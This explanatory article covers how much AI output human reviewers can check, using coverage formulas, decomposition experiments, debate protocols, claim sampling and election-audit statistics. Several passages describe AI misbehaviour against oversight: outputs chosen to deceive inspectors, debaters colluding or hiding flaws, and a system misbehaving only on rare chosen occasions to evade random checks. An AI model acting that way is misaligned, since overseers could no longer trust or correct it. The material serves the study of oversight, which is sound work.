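# Human audit budgets: how much AI output people can check, and what happens when they fall behind

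## What an audit budget is and how coverage falls

An audit budget is the hours of trusted, competent human checking that an organisation has available in a given period. Many plans for using AI safely depend on one because they have a person check an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. For example, an engineer reads the code, or an editor compares the report with its sources. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human overseers for high-risk systems. These hours grow slowly, through hiring and training, while AI output can grow much faster. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code.

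A checkable pipeline is a process in which AI systems produce work in pieces that people, or tools people trust, can inspect before the work is used. One form is split-up work, in which somebody divides a large task into subtasks (called decomposition) and inspectors check the pieces, such as one function of a program or one step of a proof. The other is a running system, in which an AI agent (a program in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal) works continuously and people see either a sample of its outputs or the flagged ones. In the review process that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then follows it. Designers can set these checkpoints in advance, the agent can request one when it is uncertain, or the software that coordinates the agents can trigger one when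 it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

Human checking is still the norm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, of 86 deployed agent systems studied by Pan and colleagues, 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results and 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

Reviewer throughput is the number of items one reviewer can check properly in an hour or a day. Coverage is the share of outputs that a person checks. The detection rate is the chance that a reviewer who checks a faulty item notices the fault. A century of research on factory inspection has found that this rate is below 100% even for skilled inspectors. An organisation can estimate it by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, also recommends planting faults to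 keep reviewers in the habit of looking. The escape rate is the share of faulty items that pass into use unnoticed, either because nobody checked them or because a reviewer missed the fault.

### The coverage formula

Coverage follows from four quantities:

coverage = (reviewers × hours each) ÷ (outputs × hours per check), with a maximum of 1

Naito (2026) states the same constraint as V × L ≤ C in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that AI-written submissions could overwhelm. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, coverage is C/(V × L).

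A hypothetical team has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking outputs, at ten minutes per item. The team checks 360 items a day, so its coverage is 36% with 1,000 daily outputs and 4.5% with 8,000. If it picks items at random, the chance of catching a given fault is coverage times detection rate. At a detection rate of 70%, that chance is about 25% with 1,000 outputs and about 3% with 8,000. The table also uses a hypothetical figure of 2% for the share of outputs that are faulty.

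| Outputs per day | Coverage | Share of faults caught | Faults present | Faults caught | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 100% | 70% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 36% | 25% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 8,000 | 4.5% | 3% | 160 | 5 | 155 |

Reviewers catch five faults a day in every row, so a manager who watches only reported faults sees no reason for alarm, even as the number that escape rises from two to 155. Naito makes the general point that institutions observe and adjust to only the errors that somebody detects. To get coverage at 8,000 outputs back to 36%, the organisation would need 80 reviewers, or equally good checks that take 75 seconds. Reviewers can still estimate how common faults are from a random sample of 4.5%, but nearly all the individual faults remain in place. In published experiments on monitored AI systems, researchers usually assume that people can check only a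 small share of the outputs.

A team can improve on random selection with triage, which means sorting outputs by likely risk or validity so that people spend their time where it matters most. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for business use, sends a case to a person when the system's stated confidence is low, and measures how much human review each system needs to reach a given reliability. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed quite different amounts. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, one required human review of 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability and the other 29.6%. At that reliability, a team making 360 checks a day could handle about 920 outputs from the first system or about 1,220 from the second.

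The time per check is an average, and individual checks vary widely. Naito contrasts a patent application of three claims and ten pages with one of fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Each application counts as one submission. Naito also divides a check into deciding what kind of statement it is (a fact, an inference or an opinion), judging it by the standard that fits, and acting on the verdict. More accurate AI mainly shortens the judging, partly for a bad reason, since people who rarely find errors look less hard for them. The time spent acting does not shrink, because every accepted output may need someone to act on it.

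### Why hiring falls behind

Coverage falls over time whenever the load on reviewers grows faster than their hours. If load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the review staff by a fixed number of people, load eventually overtakes capacity, however large the starting margin. Naito adds that a larger margin helps little. If load grows 30% a year, a one-time doubling of an otherwise fixed review staff postpones the point at which load exceeds capacity by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the time left.

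The mathematics is sound, but the growth rates are assumptions, and Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument also concerns fields such as patents, court filings and peer review, where anyone may submit and the institution cannot control how much arrives. A company that runs its own AI agents, however, decides how many to run, so it can slow the growth of the load by giving up some output.

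### Checks that need no person

Some checking is mechanical. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of its language, and it can do so for 8,000 programs about as easily as for 1,000. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economics paper on which parts of a job produce work and which parts judge it, builds this into the formula. If a share m of the checking is mechanical, then

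checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human load)

again with a maximum of 1. Human load is the number of outputs times the human time each one still needs. In Gan's own example m is 0.2 and reviewers have the capacity for half the human load, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the volume of output doubles, capacity covers only a quarter of the load and the checked share falls to 0.4. With m = 1 it stays at 1 however much the volume grows.

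With mechanical checks, the checked share falls towards m as output grows, rather than towards zero. If a fifth of the illustrative team's checking were mechanical and the human part still took ten minutes an item, the checked share would be about 49% at 1,000 outputs a day and 24% at 8,000, and it would never fall below 20%.

How reassuring that floor is depends on what the mechanical checks can detect. A tool compares work with a stated requirement, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that no such tool can determine whether the requirement is what people wanted. The checked share therefore combines mechanical and human checks, which are not interchangeable. Gan notes that the formula describes only capacity and gives no error rate for unchecked work.

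### When human checking is the binding constraint

A constraint is binding when it limits the result so that increasing anything else has no effect. Suppose the illustrative team's employer puts nothing into use without a human check, and call work that has passed this check "safe output", though some of it will still contain faults. The reviewers can check 360 outputs a day. If the AI system produces 300, the reviewers have time to spare, and a faster system raises safe output. Once it produces 360, a better model or ten times the computing power makes no difference to safe output. Only more reviewer hours, or quicker checks of the same quality, can raise it.

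*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI in software development, makes the same distinction between the rate at which AI produces candidate changes and the rate at which trustworthy changes reach users. Requiring a person to read every line limits AI agents' output to what people can review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends this to the whole economy, arguing that the scarce resource shifts from the ability to do work to the ability to verify it. In the model in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026), adding reviewers increases the amount of AI output a firm can safely ship.

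Whether an audit budget is large enough depends on the share of outputs the employer requires to be checked, as well as on the staff. If the employer requires checks on only one output in ten, the same 360 checks are enough for 3,600 outputs a day. The required share should depend on how much damage a missed fault would do, and an organisation that has never set one cannot tell whether it is over budget.

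Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does, although the older worry about oversight is that AI will one day produce work too difficult for any expert to judge. They quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if its staff cannot review code as fast as its Claude models write it. Their argument seems right for work that experts can still follow. It means that a pipeline can lose the safeguard of human review even when an expert could check any given item in it.

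### Waiting, thinner checks and skipped checks

When output exceeds the budget, work waits, checks get thinner, or work skips the check. Most organisations will see some mixture.

Holding every output until someone has checked it protects safety best. At 1,000 outputs and 360 checks a day, the queue grows by 640 items daily. After a five-day week it holds 3,200, nearly nine days of checking. The escape rate stays at 30% for the illustrative team because nothing goes out unread. However, the delay could lead an organisation to drop the check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when a system can repair a security flaw in seconds, an organisation will come to treat human approval as a bottleneck and remove it. That prediction is based on incentives and psychology, not measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that organisations will keep tolerating a long queue.

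Rushed checks are harder to notice than skipped ones because they don't lower coverage. The illustrative team could reach 100% coverage of its 1,000 items by spending 3.6 minutes on each instead of ten. It would catch more faults than before only if its detection rate at that pace stayed above 25%. At 8,000 outputs, it would have 27 seconds for each. Some of the best evidence that haste harms review comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the time they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

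Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI software. They compared proposed code changes at 224 organisations in early 2024 with those up to mid-2026. Over that period, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person reviewed held at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier level. On changes with traces of AI, they fell to 36%. Comments are an imperfect proxy, since a reviewer who reads closely and finds nothing leaves none, and the data do not show whether reviewers read less closely or the code became cleaner or wordier. A count of completed reviews would have shown little sign of a problem. The same was true at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where Gan found that the number of reviews per paper had held at about four since 2021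 while the reviews became shorter and the reviewers less confident.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the condition oversight saturation and describes how it develops. Reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right, and repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Over time, they may also lose the skill to judge the work. All of this can happen well before any visible failure.

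A team that deliberately reviews one output in ten at random knows its coverage and can work out its escape rate, which it can't do when checks are skipped without a plan. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the workers who are worst at verifying respond to a tight time budget by handing tasks to AI and not checking the results, because doing the tasks themselves would take too long and their checks would achieve little. Bodkin and colleagues' open-source data include 42 accounts that use automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026. Among repositories that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40%, so part of the drop comes from a change in which projects these accounts submitted to.

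## A task split into a million steps: checking the parts and the whole

Splitting a hard task into small pieces could let people check much more AI output with the same audit budget. If the pieces are small enough for a weak AI system to do, a person should be able to check each one quickly, and nobody has to trust a powerful system with the whole task. Reviewers would also need less expertise, so more people could do the checking.

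Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took the idea to its limit in a model called HCH. As Wentworth (2024) describes it in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a person does a little of the work and passes smaller questions to a few AI systems, which do the same in turn, until the questions are small enough to answer at once. Researchers call the general approach factored cognition. The non-profit Ought focused mainly on it, and *Ought*, an index of posts about its work, lists experiments on solving maths problems by relay and evaluating arguments in parts. But in experiments by Beth Barnes in 2020, cited by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a dishonest arguer could break an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent could not find the faulty one.

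### The million-step experiment

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) split a task into steps about as small as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will on average fail after about 100 moves.

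Meyerson and colleagues used a separate language model call for each move. The call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. No call included a long history of moves, and the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

The system then removed errors in two ways. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), since both suggested that the model had become confused. Answers past about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against something like one in 1,000 for shorter ones. The system also put each move to a vote, sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree on one rival answer, the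 vote picks the right move with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

The table applies this formula to an error rate of one in 1,000, assuming that errors are independent.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

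Longer tasks need a larger k, but k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Total cost therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s, so a task of a million steps costs about 2,000 times as much as a task of a thousand. Splitting the task into larger pieces costs much more, because votes must match exactly and long sequences of moves seldom do when they contain errors. At the same error rate, giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive.

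The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, and a required lead of three votes. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and for no apparent reason the model's individual answers were wrong far more often on a few moves than on the rest. Discarding suspect answers reduced these repeated errors, which matter because AI checkers that share a weakness can outvote the correct answer.

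Unlike most work, the puzzle had a known procedure and a known correct answer. The researchers put a winning strategy in every prompt, so each call only had to carry it out. Because they knew the correct move at every step, they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves, choose k before the full run and confirm the result afterwards. They acknowledge that ordinary code could have solved the puzzle. Code could also check a solution, so in terms of Gan's formula, all the checking here could be mechanical.

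A legal brief or a new piece of research has no answer key. Voting doesn't need one, but it works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model usually makes the same mistake, extra votes make that mistake more likely to win. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues also had models do the splitting, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, which again has a known answer. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

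### What the same checks would cost people

Checking each of the 1,048,575 moves for ten seconds would take a person about 2,900 hours. The ten-person team in the earlier example, with 60 hours of checking a day, would need 49 working days. A random 1% sample would take about 29 hours, or half a day for the team. But a single wrong move is enough to spoil the solution, and the sample would have only a 1% chance of including it.

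Splitting a task makes each check shorter but increases the number of checks, so the total checking time can rise or fall. Suppose a report takes ten hours to check as a whole. If it is split into 100 pieces that take five minutes each, checking them all takes a little over eight hours. If it is split into 1,000 pieces, checking takes nearly 17 hours even at one minute each, because the reviewer still has to open every piece, read its instructions and record a verdict.

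None of that time goes to checking whether the pieces together produce the right result. The strategy in the Hanoi prompts works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, a system could follow it perfectly and finish with the whole tower on the wrong peg. A reviewer who compared each of the 524,287 moves with the instructions would find nothing wrong.

Software has the same problem where its parts meet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who follows the documentation for a library (a package of ready-made code), while the live system runs a different version of the library. The new code matches the documentation, but the program still fails. Wentworth describes a harder case, in which 100 workers at a company each make one part of an expensive product that they can't test repeatedly. The product fails at launch, and even afterwards the worker who made one connector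 can't tell whether it caused the failure, because finding out would be a large project of its own.

Somebody therefore has to check the plan and the assembled result as well as the parts, which takes the broad expertise that decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps are still safer, since each agent sees little, can affect little and has less chance to collude with others. Those limits are useful whether or not anyone checks the steps. However, an agent that sees only one step cannot notice that the overall plan is harmful.

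### Can people check the outputs that matter most?

Some outputs may be impossible for anyone to check as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. He considers "pivotal acts", actions powerful enough to prevent the next AI project from destroying the world. He reasons that people can't perform such an act today, so an AI that could plan one would have to know things about the world that they don't. Without that knowledge, they couldn't work out what its plan would do. If they could follow every effect of the plan beforehand, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field, and so too weak for the job. He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and sufficient to save the world.

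Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI can choose its outputs to deceive the people inspecting them. Splitting the task into steps helps little against this, because each step of a harmful plan may look innocent on its own.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks that Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He argues that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. The work he has in mind includes alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers can recognise a good paper that they could not have written, and engineers can test a new chip far more easily than they could design it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, offers more everyday examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and a visitor can quickly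 try out a website that took engineers years to build.

Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano is right about this at about zero. He writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had missed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix those faults. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble, because they don't know which questions to ask about the work they get back. He makes a similar point about code from a contractor. Software tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program. Even so, he thinks there is a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most alignment work, though he doesn't expect that to be the usual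 result.

Commenters on Wentworth's post replied that a buyer doesn't need the best possible product, only a good one given the time available to choose it. A code reviewer who can't follow a program can also send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works well for faults that leave the reviewer uncertain, but not for faults the reviewer confidently overlooks, which are the kind a deceptive AI would aim for.

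The two sides are partly describing different properties of the same outputs. A visitor can see at once that Wei's website loads, but can't see whether it leaks passwords. Christiano's examples are strongest when a test reveals the property that matters, and Wentworth's are strongest when the person checking doesn't know that the property exists. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim than Wentworth, that no output people can check would be enough. Christiano's everyday examples don't refute this claim, since none involves a plan to change the world, but Yudkowsky doesn't prove that a series of modest, checkable advances could never be enough.

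Even if Christiano is right, the volume of work can exceed the audit budget. If an engineer needs ten hours to write a program and one hour to check someone else's, an AI system that writes 100 programs a day creates 100 hours of checking a day.

### Debate as a way to save human judgments

A reviewer may be able to quickly confirm a flaw that somebody points out, even if they would never have found it themselves. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to oversee AI based on this idea. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to settle. However, the original theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so it did not establish whether a real system would have enough to argue for the truth.

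*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses that problem. In the simplest form of its scheme, one AI writes out all its reasoning, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and a person judges only that step. In the Hanoi task, one system would list all 1,048,575 moves and its opponent would name the bad one. A person would spend ten seconds checking that move instead of 2,900 hours checking all of them.

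The paper's main result covers any computation whose length grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, including computations that depend on human judgment along the way. People must supply only a constant number of judgments, however long the computation is. An honest debater needs only moderately more computing effort than solving the problem takes, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory, the debaters' work grows at most in proportion to T log T, and the work of the automated part of the judge grows at most in proportion to S log T. The paper extends the result to human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next, and to cases where the AI proposes its own solution and argues for it.

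The guarantee depends on the debater writing out reasoning that people could have checked in full, given enough time. If Yudkowsky is right, the most consequential plans have no such reasoning, because people lack the knowledge to judge the steps. The guarantee also requires the two systems to actually compete. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to find ways to cooperate against the people who set them up as opponents, and then the second debater would not point out the flaw.

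In this scheme, too, people make their judgments during training. Once the AI is in use, the two systems still debate, but no person takes part, and users accept an answer unless the opposing system objects. People then check none of the working system's outputs, and its safety depends on how well the training carried over.

An organisation could instead ask a person to settle one disputed step for every output in daily use. That would shorten each check without reducing the number of outputs. At 8,000 outputs a day and ten seconds per dispute, the checks would take about 22 hours, well within the illustrative team's 60 hours. If disputes typically took ten minutes each, the checks would take more than 1,300 hours.

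Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. For a large change to a program, the AI would have to document how and why every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debaters could avoid this by splitting the claim into smaller claims and arguing about only one of them, then splitting that one again. But Barnes found in experiments that a dishonest debater can choose the split so that its opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't locate it.

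A 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability that it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover can't find a mistaken probability, the estimator wins. An argument with a flaw that neither side can locate therefore fails, whereas it could succeed under the older rules, which left the prover's opponent to find the flaw.

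The paper proves that an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator if the prover can split the problem into solvable parts in a stable way. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computation, even when the prover's argument is unstable or deliberately obscure.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims have only a small effect on the probability of its conclusion. A chain of 100 independent claims that must all hold is unstable, because lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. The case that a program works is more stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because doubt about any one test doesn't affect most of the evidence. The protocol rejects correct arguments when the prover can't find a stable way to split them,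 so it gives up some useful work for safety. The amount lost in practice depends on how many real problems have stable solutions, which can't be determined from the theory.

A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who have since joined the paper as authors found and fixed the error. The episode gives some support to Wentworth's view that checking is hard, because the original authors missed the error even though they were experts writing about how to catch flawed arguments. It also supports Christiano's view, because other people found the error. For the 2023 paper, the authors had a computer check a formal version of the theorem on variable human judgments.

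*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) continue this theoretical work. The second paper develops protocols that use a single AI prover instead of two debaters, which could remove the need to trust that two AIs will really oppose each other. Experiments are less advanced than the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard test questions, but the judge in most of those experiments was a language model, so the results give little indication of how many hours of human checking debate would save.

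## What a small sample proves: AI-written reports and election audits

A reviewer who doesn't have time to read a whole AI-written document can check a few of its claims and accept the document if those are true. If it makes 80 claims, finding that five are true is weak evidence that the other 75 all are. Yet election officials can confirm who won a race with millions of voters by examining fewer than 100 ballots. The reviewer wants a document with no errors, while the officials only need to show that errors were too few to change the winner.

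### How a bad document passes

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who picks b of a document's n claims at random and judges each one perfectly. A sound document has no false claims, so it always passes. A bad document has f false or unsupported claims, and it passes only if the reviewer picks none of them.

The chance of that comes from counting. There are C(n, b) different sets of b claims that the reviewer could pick, and C(n − f, b) of those sets contain only true claims. Every set is equally likely, so

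chance that a bad document passes = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

If a report makes ten claims and two are false, a reviewer who checks five can pick 252 different sets, 56 of which miss both false claims. If the reviewer picks at random, the report passes 22% of the time. If it makes 80 claims, two of them false, and the reviewer still checks five, it passes 88% of the time.

The reviewer also wants to know how likely it is that a document that passed is sound. That depends on how common sound documents were to begin with. If p is the share of sound documents and q is the chance that a bad one passes, then

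probability that a passing document is sound = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Bańka and Chudziak set p at one half, so 50 of every 100 documents are sound. With ten claims per document, all 50 sound documents pass and so do about 11 bad ones, so 50 of the 61 that pass (82%) are sound. With 80 claims per document, about 44 bad ones pass and the figure drops to 53%, compared with 50% if every document were accepted unread.

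The table applies both formulas to documents with two false claims.

| Claims in the document | Coverage with five checks | Chance that a bad document passes | Chance that a passing document is sound | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 25% | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88% | 53% | 40 |

To stay at 80%, the reviewer has to check half the claims, however long the document is. A bad document passes only if both false claims are in the unchecked half. Each has about an even chance of being there, so both are there about a quarter of the time. To reach 90%, the reviewer has to check roughly two-thirds of the claims, such as seven of ten or 53 of 80.

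Bańka and Chudziak also give a rule of thumb for the number of checks that holds the bad-pass chance at q, b ≈ (n ÷ f) × ln(1 ÷ q). It works when the reviewer reads only a small part of the document, and otherwise gives too high a number. For 80 claims and a q of 25%, it gives 55 checks, while the exact answer is 40. Under both calculations, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the document.

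Whether 80% is good enough depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound document does V units of good and accepting a bad one does L units of harm, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of soundness is at least L ÷ (V + L). A target of 80% is therefore right when a bad document does four times as much harm as a sound one does good. With five checks, the ten-claim document meets that target and the 20-claim document doesn't.

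### Testing the model

To test the formulas, Bańka and Chudziak assembled documents from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims labeled by whether texts and tables support them. They repeated the main test on FEVER, a similar collection that uses only text. For every setting, they built 1,000 sound documents and 1,000 bad ones and simulated 20 random checks of each, using the labels in place of a perfect reviewer.

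In simulations with five checks and two false claims, the results for documents of ten and 80 claims matched the formulas. The pass rate across all documents rose from 61% at ten claims to 94% at 80, so an organisation that tracked only that rate would have thought quality was improving.

Bad documents were easier to catch when they contained more errors, but long ones still often passed. Documents with five false claims passed 0.3% of the time when they had ten claims in total and 72% of the time when they had 80. Raising the number of checks on those 80-claim documents from three to ten lowered the pass rate from 82% to 50%. Length mattered much less when the number of errors grew in proportion to it. With a fifth of the claims false at every length, the chance that a passing document was sound fell only from 0.82 to 0.76.

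The close match between simulation and formula is unsurprising, because the researchers built the documents to satisfy the model's assumptions. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how many errors real AI-written documents contain or how well people check them. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge this, and add that real errors may be related to one another and that some claims matter more than others.

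The fixed starting point of one half also favors long documents, which have more chances to go wrong. Suppose instead that each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false. A ten-claim document then has a 90% chance of containing no errors, and an 80-claim document has a 45% chance. Checking five claims and finding no errors raises the first figure to 95% but the second only to 47%, because 75 of the longer document's claims remain unchecked.

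A writer who expects a spot check of fixed size can improve the odds of passing by adding trivial but true claims. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the document's length. A reviewer could also start with the claims the conclusion depends on, which would make padding less useful. A pass would then be evidence about those claims but provide little evidence about the rest.

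### When reviewers miss things

If a reviewer notices only 80% of the false claims they check, checking five claims in the ten-claim document leaves a 34% chance that a bad document passes, up from 22%. To keep an 80% chance that the document is sound, the reviewer then has to check seven of the ten claims, or 50 of 80 in a longer one.

The same reasoning applies to a stream of separate outputs. At 5% coverage and an 80% detection rate, the chance of catching any particular faulty item is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, so a single bad item escapes 96% of the time. If there are k bad items and the reviewer's chances of catching them are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

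1 − 0.96^k

| Bad items | Chance of catching at least one | Average number caught | Average number that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 17 | 50% | 0.7 | 16.3 |
| 74 | 95% | 3 | 71 |
| 113 | 99% | 4.5 | 108.5 |

A small sample is therefore much better for detecting a problem than for removing the bad items. With 74 bad items, the organisation will almost certainly learn that it has a problem, but about 71 of them will already be in use unless it holds the whole batch until the sample is checked. The warning is most valuable when one AI model produced everything, because reviewers can learn from a single fault what kind of mistake to search for in the rest.

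The same calculation can start from the sample size and give a limit on the number of bad items. If a team checks 400 of 8,000 outputs at random, with the same detection rate, and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that the batch contains fewer than 74 bad items. A fault rate below about 1% would be reassuring for product descriptions, but not for changes to a payment system, where one bad item could empty an account.

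These figures assume that the reviewer's chance of catching each fault is independent of the others. If the 74 faults share a feature that the reviewer doesn't recognise as wrong, the detection rate for all of them may be close to zero, and a clean sample means very little. The figures also overstate how well sampling works against an AI system that misbehaves only on rare occasions it chooses, because it needs to succeed only once and a random check will usually miss that occasion.

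### Why 61 ballots can confirm an election

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost.

Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, explain the most economical version, the ballot-comparison audit. It requires a record of how the voting system read each individual ballot. Officials draw ballots at random, read them by eye and compare each one with its record. At a risk limit of 10%, they can stop once the number of ballots examined, n, satisfies

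n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) ÷ m

Here m is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of ballots on which the machine overstated that lead by one vote and by two, and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers on which it understated the lead by one and by two. With a margin of 10% and no errors, officials must check 48 ballots. Each one-vote overstatement adds 14 ballots, and each two-vote overstatement adds 70. A sample with many errors therefore keeps growing and may end in a full count.

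A stricter risk limit changes the constant. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes from Berkeley, gives a form that works for any risk limit α. When the officials find no errors, it reduces to

n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − m ÷ 2γ)

The number γ is a small safety factor, 1.03905, which keeps a single two-vote error from forcing a full hand count. For a risk limit of 5% and a margin of 10%, the formula gives 2.996 ÷ 0.0493, or 60.7, so the officials need to check 61 ballots.

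The reasoning behind that number is much like the reasoning for the 74 bad items. The worst error on one ballot, reading a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, shifts the lead by two votes. A false lead of 10% therefore requires the machine to have misread at least 5% of all ballots. Each random draw then has at least a one-in-20 chance of hitting a misread ballot, so the chance that 59 draws in a row miss is at most 0.95^59, just under 5%. The safety factor raises the sample from 59 ballots to 61.

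The number of ballots cast matters here only through the margin, which is a share of that number. Reversing a ten-point result takes 500 misread ballots out of 10,000, or 500,000 out of ten million, which is one in 20 either way. Closer results require larger samples. At a 10% risk limit, if the sample contains no errors, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires checking 96 ballots for a margin of 5%, 480 for 1% and 2,400 for 0.2%.

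They also describe an actual audit in Merced County, California, in 2011. The county scanned the 7,120 ballots from a city election, and a doctoral student's software read the images. The lead in the mayor's race was 2.7% of the ballots cast, so the minimum sample was 178. The auditors drew 198 to allow for a couple of small errors, found that every ballot matched the software's reading, and stopped. The software's count gave the same winners as the official count, so the audit also confirmed the official result.

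Much larger elections require only slightly larger samples. Stark (2023) calculates that about 70 ballots would be enough for a presidential contest in California at a 5% risk limit, if the reported results are accurate. Comparing whole batches instead of individual ballots would require checking about 26,700 ballots. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, of a U.S. Senate race with a lead of nearly 1.2 million votes among about ten million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). By the formula above, a ballot-comparison audit of that race at a 5% risk limit would need 51 ballots if it found no errors.

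Some states instead fix the share of ballots to recount. Wyoming's legislature required counties to hand-count 5% of ballots in certain races in 2026, and Pennsylvania's counties recount 2% or 2,000 ballots, whichever is fewer, alongside a risk-limiting audit. A fixed share is easy to explain, but it can check too many ballots in some races and too few in others. In a race with 100,000 ballots and a ten-point margin, 5% is 5,000 ballots, far more than necessary. In a race with 2,000 ballots and a one-point margin, it is only 100, fewer than the 480 Lindeman and Stark call for even at their looser 10% risk limit.

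### What makes the small sample work

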